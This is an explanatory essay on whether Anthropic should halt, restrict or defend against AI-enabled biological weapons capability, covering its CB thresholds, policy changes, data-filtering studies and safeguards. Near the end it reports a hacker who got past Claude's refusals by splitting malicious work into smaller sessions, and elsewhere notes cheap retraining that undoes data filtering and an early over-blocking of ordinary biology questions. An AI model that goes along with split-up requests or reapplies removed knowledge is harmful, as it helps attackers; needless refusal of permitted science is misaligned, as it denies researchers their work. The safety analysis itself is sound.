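# Whether a safety-focused AI company should stop advancing dangerous biological capabilities or build defences when its rivals will not stop

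## The choice and the capability it concerns

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models. Some say they exist to make AI safe, yet their models have become good enough at biology that they might help someone make a biological weapon. Rivals build similar models, so no company can remove the danger alone. A company in this position can stop advancing these capabilities, stay at the frontier while guarding its models against misuse, or put its effort into defences such as vaccines and early detection of outbreaks. Those defences would help no matter whose model an attacker had used.

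Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, faced this choice publicly in 2026. In June it launched an in-house drug-discovery programme for diseases that pharmaceutical companies neglect. The trade publication R&D World doubted that this made Anthropic a drug developer, and saw the programme largely as a way to look like one to the drug companies that buy its software. In September Reuters reported that the company had built a "wet lab", a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area (published by NDTV as *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*). Anthropic already had wet labs, which SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) mentions in its account of a May conference. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Bay Area lab is not specifically for drug discovery, and the company runs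 no clinical trials for now.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the Reuters story. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) notes that the model was the company's first release since it called for the industry to pace frontier development. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated it as having "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities.

### What CB-1 and CB-2 mean

CB stands for chemical and biological, and CB-1 and CB-2 are thresholds in the policy Anthropic uses to decide what protections a model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, gives their full wording. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. A model crosses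 CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to inventing new types of such weapons, so that a well-funded team could go from design to use without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

Both thresholds concern uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. To take a harmless example, someone who has never made bread may bake a decent loaf with a model's help after failing with a recipe website. That is novice uplift, the concern behind CB-1. A master baker needs no help with a plain loaf, but a model might let him develop in a week a bread that would have taken him a season, or let a rich bakery manage without him. That is expert uplift, which is closer to what CB-2 covers. A model that recites a textbook perfectly gives no uplift to a reader who owns the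 textbook, which is why companies run trials that compare people using a model with people who have only the internet.

Anthropic has not shown that Opus 5.5 reaches CB-1. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model does, and it applies the matching protections as a precaution. Its finding that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2 is less clear-cut than it sounds. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, its strongest earlier model, and shared several weaknesses that had ruled Mythos 5.1 out. It held the Mythos 5.1 judgement "with some uncertainty". The company had said that Mythos 5, released in June, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, even though it fell short of the threshold.

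The threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that the older text referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic describes the new text as a clarification. The new threshold appears harder to meet, since a model could greatly help a competent team without replacing a world-class specialist. Anthropic also runs most of the tests in-house. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, wrote that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. CB-1 and CB-2 are therefore best read as Anthropic's careful estimate of its own product, on a scale it also wrote.

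### The same knowledge, for medicine and for harm

Dual-use knowledge can serve good or harmful ends, as lock-picking can help a locksmith or a burglar. Biological knowledge is unusually dual-use. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the same information underlies bioweapons, antidotes and vaccines.

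The capability has concrete benefits for drug design. Many drugs work by sticking to one protein in the body and disabling it, so an early step in making such a drug is to find a molecule that sticks, known as a binder. Anthropic had two of its models design binders for 15 target proteins, and two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. They found working binders for 14 of the 15, with strong ones for at least six, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Deutscher (2026) reports a smaller test of Mythos 5.1 in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*. Half of the model's candidate molecules were hits, compared with the usual 10% to 15% in protein-design projects. The test had only 12 molecules and the company was reporting on its own model, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

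Turning a binder into a medicine takes years of human trials, which most candidate drugs fail. Binders also have uses outside drugs, such as catching the virus on the strip of a home test, and vaccine designers work with the same knowledge of how proteins fold and fit together. Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told the May conference that the company wants to shorten research and development in the field by a factor of ten. When research is delayed, patients can die waiting for a treatment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has written that a disease killed his father only a few years before a cure arrived.

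The harms, by contrast, are unlikely in any given year but could be enormous. Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it singles out biology because a virus could spread far beyond the people an attacker first targeted. People who work on the problem often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. That attack was chemical and stayed local, but they fear a similar group with expert help and a weapon that spreads.

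Nobody can say with much authority how likely this is. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have reached no consensus on the level of risk. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Informed opinion cannot replace measurement, but the risk is hard to measure because no researcher can ethically let someone build a weapon to see whether the model helped.

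### Four ways to stop

"Stopping" can mean leaving biology out of a model's training, building the model and not releasing it, releasing it with its biological abilities restricted, or giving up frontier development altogether. An argument for one of these may not support another.

Leaving biology out of training is hard, though it would be the neatest option if it worked, because a company could keep its coding assistant and drop the hazard. A general model picks up much of its biology as a by-product of learning to predict text, which includes scientific papers, textbooks and online discussion of biology. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models absorb virology and genetic engineering in the same process that teaches them finance and fan fiction. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading experts to comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. A developer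 can filter out the biological documents, but cannot easily remove the general skills that make the knowledge useful, such as reading a paper closely or working out why a procedure failed. A model with web access can also look up some of the missing facts.

The closest evidence comes from computer security. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for security tasks, but the model still outperformed its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on them, which the company attributed to "general capability gains". Leaving out the training does seem to have limited the model, because Opus 5 remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the software flaws it found. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that Mythos's larger size explained part of that gap. He predicted that leaving out the training would cause some delay but "won't work for long". It is unclear whether biology behaves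 like computer security.

Some of Claude's biological capability comes from deliberate training. According to SynBioBeta, Kauderer-Abrams told the audience in May that Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to undergo extensive biology training and that later models had much more. Anthropic could therefore stop this training at any time, but it would lose much of the skill its drug programme depends on. Its models would also keep an unknown amount of biological capability, which would grow as they improve.

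A company can also build a capable model and let only its own scientists use it, in their own lab. This could preserve some of the medical benefit, though outsiders could not use the model for either good or harm. The main remaining danger is theft. A model is a very large file of numbers, its trained parameters or "weights", and anyone who copies the file has the model. At the other extreme, a company can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The company can build in safeguards, but users can remove them, and the company cannot recall the copies.

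Anthropic now uses restricted release. In September it released one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable 5.1 is open to the public and blocks certain tasks in biology and other dual-use fields. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The blocks are safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse of a model. The safeguards Anthropic lists for CB-1 models include software that screens requests and answers in real time, rewards for people who report ways around the screening, and security against theft of the weights.

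Trusted access means giving the restricted abilities only to vetted users, much as a pharmacy keeps some medicines behind the counter. A university group whose work on a harmless enzyme keeps triggering the screening could apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) mentions the program as the route for researchers hindered by the safeguards.

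Restrictions on a model can block ordinary questions and still let some of the wrong people through. Fable 5 at first blocked so many ordinary biology questions that in August Anthropic cut the blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In September Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases of users whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses, which scientists also do to understand pandemics. Bettelheim and Owens write that the company admitted that it is hard to tell intent in such cases and that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls".

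Of these decisions, only leaving frontier development altogether would end the company's part in the by-product problem, because the company would no longer train general models whose biological capabilities advance along with the rest. It would also sacrifice far more than under the other decisions, giving up its main product and probably most of its influence over what others do. Other frontier developers would carry on, and so would the makers of smaller, specialised biological models. No decision by Anthropic about Claude would have affected, for example, the work that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute announced in August. Specialised models helped them design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these worked, the Hindustan Times reported.

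### Stopping and defending at once

A company can also build defences, whichever of these decisions it makes. A developer that has left the frontier could spend its remaining money on vaccine research, and so could one that restricts its models. Anthropic restricts its models and, like OpenAI, has promised money to the United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab.

Stopping and building defences compete only for the resources they both use. A biologist who spends the year testing Claude for dangerous skills can't spend it designing a diagnostic test, and computing time used to train the next general model is unavailable for screening drug candidates. A company that leaves the frontier frees its research budget but loses the sales that funded it. The effect on its influence is harder to measure. Amodei and other heads of AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to make suppliers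 of synthetic DNA screen their orders. He could sign the same letter as the head of a company that had quit the frontier, but it is less clear that his signature would attract attention. The company therefore has to choose between stopping and defending when it allocates each hire or pound, but as a whole it can do both.

### Where the three positions part

Some people argue that the company should stop because it should not add to a danger it has described, and because its restraint would gain time and might spread to others. Others want it to stay at the frontier. They argue that the capability will arrive whatever the company does, and that the world is safer if a developer that guards its models is among the first to have it and can move the rest of the industry toward similar safeguards. Those who put defences first argue that no one company controls when the capability arrives, so effort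 is best spent making an attack harder to carry out and easier to survive.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether Anthropic stopping would delay the capability by years or by a few weeks, and whether its rivals would slow down too or take its customers and speed up. Vaccines and tests take time to make and distribute, so they may not keep pace with models that improve every few months. Settling these facts would still leave the question of whether "someone else would do it anyway" can justify doing something dangerous.

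## The case for stopping

The people who argue hardest that AI companies should stop are mostly worried about AI far more intelligent than people, rather than about biology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, believe that such an AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that responsible companies should get there first, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system do what its operators intend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by the MIRI governance researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), argues that governments should build the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI worldwide. It favours an eventual halt that would last until researchers could justify going on, which might take decades. The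 campaign group PauseAI also calls for an international pause.

Barnett and Scher list misuse, which includes biological weapons, as a risk alongside loss of control, war and lasting dictatorship. They rate the risk of misuse as high if governments keep regulating as lightly as they do now, partly because they expect companies to release very capable open-weight models. They rate it as low under a halt. Calls to stop only the biological work seem to be rare. The closest come from scientists who build or test biological models and want to keep some data about viruses out of them.

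The MIRI writers also doubt that one company could achieve much by stopping. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, from the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that if OpenAI shut down, another company or country would take its place. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims and would only slightly delay the same ending. He wants the law to close every lab. In an interview quoted by The Decoder, he said some of Anthropic's employees are "noticeably better than the pack", but he thinks the law should treat them like everyone else.

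Yudkowsky contrasts superintelligence with coal power, where every plant that campaigners prevent leaves the world a little cooler. Biological misuse falls somewhere between the two. If a popular model lacks a dangerous skill for a year, some would-be attackers may make no progress in that time, but an attacker who can switch to a rival's model loses very little. The case for one company stopping therefore depends heavily on how its work affects people other than its customers, such as rivals, thieves and governments.

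### What a leading company adds to the danger

A leading company may lead its rivals to advance too, because they can see from its releases what is possible and their investors want them to match it. Yudkowsky and Soares have heard stories of people who founded frontier companies because they feared what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would do if he got there first. In biology, a rival who reads Anthropic's account of its protein designs learns that general models can do useful laboratory work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when a safety-minded company calls restraint futile, others become less willing to make sacrifices for it.

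This counts in favour of stopping only if rivals would be slower without the leader, and Anthropic expects the opposite. Philstar (2026) reported that the company said in June that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. Yudkowsky's description of the industry supports this. Nvidia sells every AI chip it can make, so competitors would get any chips that one company gave up. This is a good reply about the speed of AI in general, but it is weaker for a particular skill, because a rival that buys the spare chips still has to decide to train its models on the same part of biology.

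A model can also cause harm through people its maker never meant to serve. Thieves could copy the weights and then remove the safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. A competitor could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. An employee could misuse a version that lacks the public safeguards.

Critics have some grounds for doubting that Anthropic would stop over the risk of theft. In an exchange that Zvi reprints, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if they could not. But according to Zvi, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the company's 2026 policy change, thinks Anthropic should not slow down merely because it can't prevent theft, even if its models could greatly accelerate AI research.

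The usual answer to the risk of theft is that a stolen model adds little danger when other developers have equally good ones. Anthropic reasoned this way in its previous policy, which let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. This reasoning does not apply to a company that passes the threshold first, and Zvi reads the new policy as allowing Anthropic to do that. A company could also improve its security, which would reduce the risk of theft without removing it.

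### Warnings from people who are still building

In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories. A sceptical reader may think that people who believed such a statement would have stopped already.

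ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of issuing vague warnings that please opposing audiences and commit the companies to nothing. An opinion piece carried by Singapore Law Watch mentions critics who saw Anthropic's June warning as hidden marketing because the announcement also promoted how powerful Claude had become. A writer on the AI Impacts blog asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say AI could be catastrophic, can't simply agree on a pause among themselves. Such suspicion could do harm in biology, because a health minister who thinks the warnings are advertising is unlikely to fund a response.

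The best reply is that people have listened to Anthropic while it was building. Zvi dislikes the 2026 policy change, but he credits the earlier policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own safety frameworks. Legislators then put the idea into SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. This is decent evidence that a company can build frontier models and still be influential, but it doesn't show whether the company would have been more persuasive if it had stopped.

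Some people think stopping would have been persuasive, because a company that gave up a product worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and explained that it could not make the product safe, would be hard to accuse of marketing. Officials who had ignored reports and open letters might want to know what it had seen. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling up its models and focus on arguing for a pause. I.M.J. McInnis, another critic Zvi quotes, says the company treats a lack of political will as outside its control, when frontier developers have a responsibility to create that will.

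Karnofsky answers that there is no broad political will to slow AI down, and that overreaching could do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a chief executive could carry out such a refusal. They expect that if Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. A government would learn much less from one executive leaving than from a company closing.

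The signal is harder to send in biology because the most convincing evidence would be a demonstration of what the model could help someone do, which a responsible company could not publish. It could brief officials in private, but the public would not learn exactly why it had stopped. If the company gave up only its work on viruses, its reasons would be easier to explain, but the smaller sacrifice would be weaker evidence of how worried it was.

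### A company judging its own case

Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is too dangerous to build, and it loses revenue if it decides not to build one. Its critics think this makes it a poor judge, even if no one there is lying. People who have spent years on a project and own shares in it tend to find the arguments for continuing more persuasive than an outsider would. Yudkowsky adds that the industry selects for optimists, because anyone who could be talked out of groundless optimism would not be running an AI company.

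Zvi's evidence is Anthropic's history. Many people understood from its staff that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but by April 2026 he considered its models clearly at that frontier. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, citing competition.

Before that, staff had defended the pledge somewhat heatedly. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, told one critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read the policy. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who also works there, says staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced it.

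These changes made it easier for the company to continue, and the rewording of CB-2 appears to have done the same. Anthropic has also taken on new duties, such as more outside scrutiny of its risk reports, but these are far less burdensome than a pause would be. If its misjudgements were unrelated to its interests, one would expect at least some of the corrections to be a heavy burden.

Thomas gives the best defence. He thinks the original policy was a bad way to manage risk, because nobody could set sensible thresholds years in advance, and he would rather the company learned this from a voluntary policy than from a law. He concedes that he and his colleagues showed poor judgement in making the commitments sound firmer than they should have. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company to account for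 breaking its word. Anthropic's interest in continuing doesn't show that continuing is a mistake.

Even if the charge of bias is fair, it does not follow that Anthropic should stop, because someone else could make the decision, such as a regulator with the power to refuse permission. Yudkowsky and Soares would give AI companies no say over a halt. Until someone else can refuse permission, outsiders have reason to discount conclusions that suit the company, such as the claim by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

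Fortune (2026) reported a similar account from a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that staff there understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Staff at any lab could believe this, but at most one lab's staff could be right.

### Leaving viruses out of the training

A developer unwilling to stop altogether can leave data about dangerous viruses out of a model's training. Biological models learn much as language models do, but from DNA sequences or the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. If the training data leaves out a group of viruses, the model can only extrapolate to them from what it has learned about other organisms.

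The best-known example is Evo, a family of models trained on genomes. The original Evo learned from bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, while Evo 2 learned from a dataset of 8.8 trillion tokens from all domains of life, according to *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025). Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and people, according to *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). They did not exclude viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers used Evo 2 to design the 16 working ones announced in August. This took 285 attempts, according to Aharony (2026) in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*.

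It is hard to say how much ability Evo 2 lost. Other researchers improved some of its dual-use abilities by training it further on the viruses missing from its training data, but they had no unfiltered version to compare it with, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Measuring the loss requires two models that differ only in what their developers left out.

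In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for models that learn from ordinary text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on all the text and others on filtered text. A simple program searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and the strict filter removed any document with at least two of them. In the gentler, two-step filter, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strict filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

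The filtered models did much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Related abilities may have suffered, because a filter that drops documents for words like "pathogen" probably drops some ordinary medicine too. The models were also weak by the standards of frontier developers. The team trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the multiple-choice proxy questions correctly, when guessing would score a quarter.

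O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back through further training. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models in which developers had tried to suppress the knowledge afterwards, but those older methods cost almost nothing to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering would still take less than $100 of computing, for someone with suitable text and the necessary skill. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or by a search tool. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested held up against retraining combined with information supplied in these ways.

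Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a similar comparison on protein models. They trained models of five sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Their widest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins, yet cut only about 5% of the entries. In one test, the models predicted how small changes to a protein would affect it. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, with a wide margin of error, and 99% as much on other proteins.

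The loss was uneven. In the largest model, the team could be confident that the filter had reduced skill on this test for only one family of viruses, the one that includes HIV. Further training on the data the filter had removed restored nearly all the lost performance, and for the largest model this cost less than $80 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and data, and it measured skill with viral proteins, which is an indirect measure of the ability to cause harm.

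These results are most relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Anthropic does not release its weights, so an outsider would normally have to steal them first. Claude's more immediate weakness is its web access, since filtered models can use information they find there. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. Their results offer some support for controlling data, because their models mostly had to be trained on a family of viruses to perform well on it, but much of the relevant protein data is already public.

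Maiwald and colleagues also describe a way to keep the knowledge for people who should have it. During training, a developer can concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, then remove that part from the version released to the public and keep the full version for vetted users. Anthropic's two versions of Claude are similar, but the public one still has the knowledge and relies on software to block it. Vetted scientists could continue their work, but the company would still hold a model that others might want to steal.

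### What stopping would cost

Researchers who test data filtering count a model's lost skill with viruses as a success, although the people who design vaccines and antiviral drugs need that skill. Aharony lists some of the work at stake. One model, trained only on sequences from before 2020, predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in the part of the COVID virus that attaches to human cells. A protein model helped researchers improve antibodies against variants that had escaped earlier antibodies, and made some bind up to 37 times more strongly. A developer who leaves out viral data therefore gives up some help in the next pandemic, and the finding that non-viral skills survive does not make up for that loss.

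Giving up biology training altogether would sacrifice more, including much of the skill behind Anthropic's drug programme. The size of this loss depends partly on whether rivals would soon build the same capability anyway, as companies usually argue when discussing harm. If so, rivals would also find many of the same drugs, and patients would only have to wait longer for them. But a rival that sells to drug companies may have little reason to work on the neglected diseases in Anthropic's own programme, so patients with those diseases could lose more.

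A company that left the frontier would also lose its staff. Yudkowsky expects that if Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. Some of Anthropic's researchers might refuse to move because they joined for its concern for safety, but nobody knows how many. Those who moved would take with them their knowledge of how to build capable models. A company that only stopped using viral data would probably lose few people. A company that keeps building loses some people too, as the September resignation showed.

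The loss of influence is harder to estimate. Kaplan said that Anthropic would "most likely lose relevance" if it stopped while others went ahead, but he was describing a company that was adding no risk of its own. A company that reaches a dangerous capability before its rivals would find that condition hard to meet. A company might also keep its influence if it stopped only some of its work. A developer that left viruses out of its models but kept its coding assistant and most of its customers would still understand the frontier, and it could publish what it had lost through the exclusion to help other developers decide whether to do the same.

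## The case for staying at the frontier with safeguards

Dario Amodei believes a company has far more influence over its rivals when it is at the frontier than when it is behind. He defended this view in October 2026 in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really is. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the reply on his blog, TheZvi.

### The race to the top

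Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". He claims that a company can build powerful AI responsibly and show everyone how, which should put pressure on its rivals to do the same. For example, if one developer screens every biology question its users ask and still has plenty of customers, legislators can require screening without much fear of ruining the industry, and a researcher with job offers from that developer and a rival can ask the rival why it doesn't screen.

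Amodei adds that setting an example works far better from the frontier, which he says he has learned repeatedly. This is plausible. A developer could screen a mediocre model perfectly and teach its rivals very little, because few customers or attackers wanted the model anyway. Screening one of the best models available is more impressive because the company gives up real sales to do it.

For the strategy to be worthwhile, the good done by better standards must also outweigh the harm of adding another strong competitor. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an openly one-sided essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies that it does. The essay argues that these researchers sped up AI development from the beginning and defended this with flawed claims about safety.

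There is some evidence that standards spread. Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). But a company can publish a framework at little expense, whereas it loses customers when it restricts its model's biology capabilities. Amodei told Calvin that competitors sometimes sell against Anthropic by advertising that their models are more permissive in biology. This is good proof, as he intended, that the safeguards are expensive, but it also suggests that some rivals saw Anthropic's example as a chance to win its customers.

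Calvin listed signs that Anthropic behaves like any other company in the race, such as $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei considers these ordinary business. He replied with a list of decisions that he says helped safety and cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and its delay in releasing Mythos. Zvi agrees that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these decisions.

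Calvin also objected to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better. He argues only that leading helps, which is a much weaker claim. If the comment were literally true, every company except the leader would have a safety reason to overtake it.

Zvi thinks Anthropic's approach suits problems that mainly need competent people who care about safety, and that the outlook is grim if the problems go much deeper. Biological misuse looks closer to the first kind. Screening requests and investigating suspicious accounts are difficult, but companies know roughly how to do both. The case for staying at the frontier is therefore stronger for biology than for superintelligence.

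### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

A company that wants to lead needs to decide what it will do if keeping up means building something it can't make safe. Anthropic's original answer was to pledge, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, not to train or release catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protections. Williams and Freund explain that this implied Anthropic would pause if the protections weren't ready.

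A footnote originally allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A later version widened this exception to cover any less careful rival at or near a danger threshold, and Anthropic said that in that case it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

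Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause. Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build protections while the others continue with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is strongest when the nearest rivals are much less careful, because a pause does less harm if the company that takes the lead has similar protections.

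For each danger threshold, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, the two differ little. Anthropic promises to keep at least its present protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It also expects to meet the industry standard, under which a developer should have a strong argument that its model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

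Anthropic's unconditional promises fall much further short of the industry standard at CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, which could do the most damage. The standard there calls for safeguards that even a well-funded, well-staffed group would be unlikely to defeat, probably including enough security to stop state hackers from stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of biological uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

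Anthropic would still hold itself to the stricter standard if it were confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. Williams and Freund add that it would also adopt stronger measures if it had a clear lead. In either case, it might have to delay a model until the measures were ready. Otherwise it can go ahead, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its unconditional promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

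In place of the pause, Anthropic took on several new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It keeps a public list of non-binding safety goals, and it will try to match a rival's better protections if the cost is similar. If the company justifies a model partly on the grounds that it adds little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, must approve the report. This check is useful because it applies to the argument that someone else would do it anyway.

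### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a bad incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because concluding that it had would require the company to add expensive protections or even pause. He also thinks no company can currently achieve some of the security the old policy pointed towards.

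Karnofsky says he always expected the first version to change a lot, because it was a new kind of risk management and other large projects he had worked on ended up almost unrecognisable. He saw such commitments mainly as a step towards regulation. In earlier writing, he suggested letting companies out of their commitments if a rival ignored them, but he also described companies delaying development when protections weren't ready, so readers could reasonably have expected Anthropic to do the same.

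His best point is about incentives, since a rule that punishes a company for honest findings will tend to discourage them. But Anthropic could have addressed this without dropping the pause, by letting an outside evaluator decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

Williams and Freund work at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, and wrote in a personal capacity. They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest retreat to a promise nobody expects the company to keep. They also value the Risk Reports because these also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

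They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act, and a report admitting high risk will not have the same effect. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken them without adding any transparency. A company at the frontier probably spreads bad practices as well as good ones.

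In their view, a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) did ask for compulsory outside evaluation and for some way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, including biological ones. It also said Congress should not override state laws without putting a rigorous federal regime in their place. But Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress that, on Calvin's reading, would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Zvi thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei again accepts that Anthropic could have handled this better. Influence over the law is one of the best reasons to stay at the frontier, so a weak bill damages his case more than a careless comment does.

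### How the safeguards work

The most basic safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get round this by rewording a request or breaking it into parts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives an example from computer security. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a hacker in Iran, but the safeguards were less consistent when the hacker spread the work over smaller sessions.

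Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor users' requests and the model's responses, provide a second check. Anthropic writes rules about which biology is acceptable and trains the classifier on examples created from those rules. When the classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the classifier also blocks a "safety margin" of questions that are very probably harmless, so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

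Through monitoring, investigators can notice that several accounts are working on the same worrying project, even when no single message reveals it, then ban them and warn the authorities. This is harder when Anthropic has agreed not to keep a business customer's data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new system that stores the data under the customer's control and still looks for misuse. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

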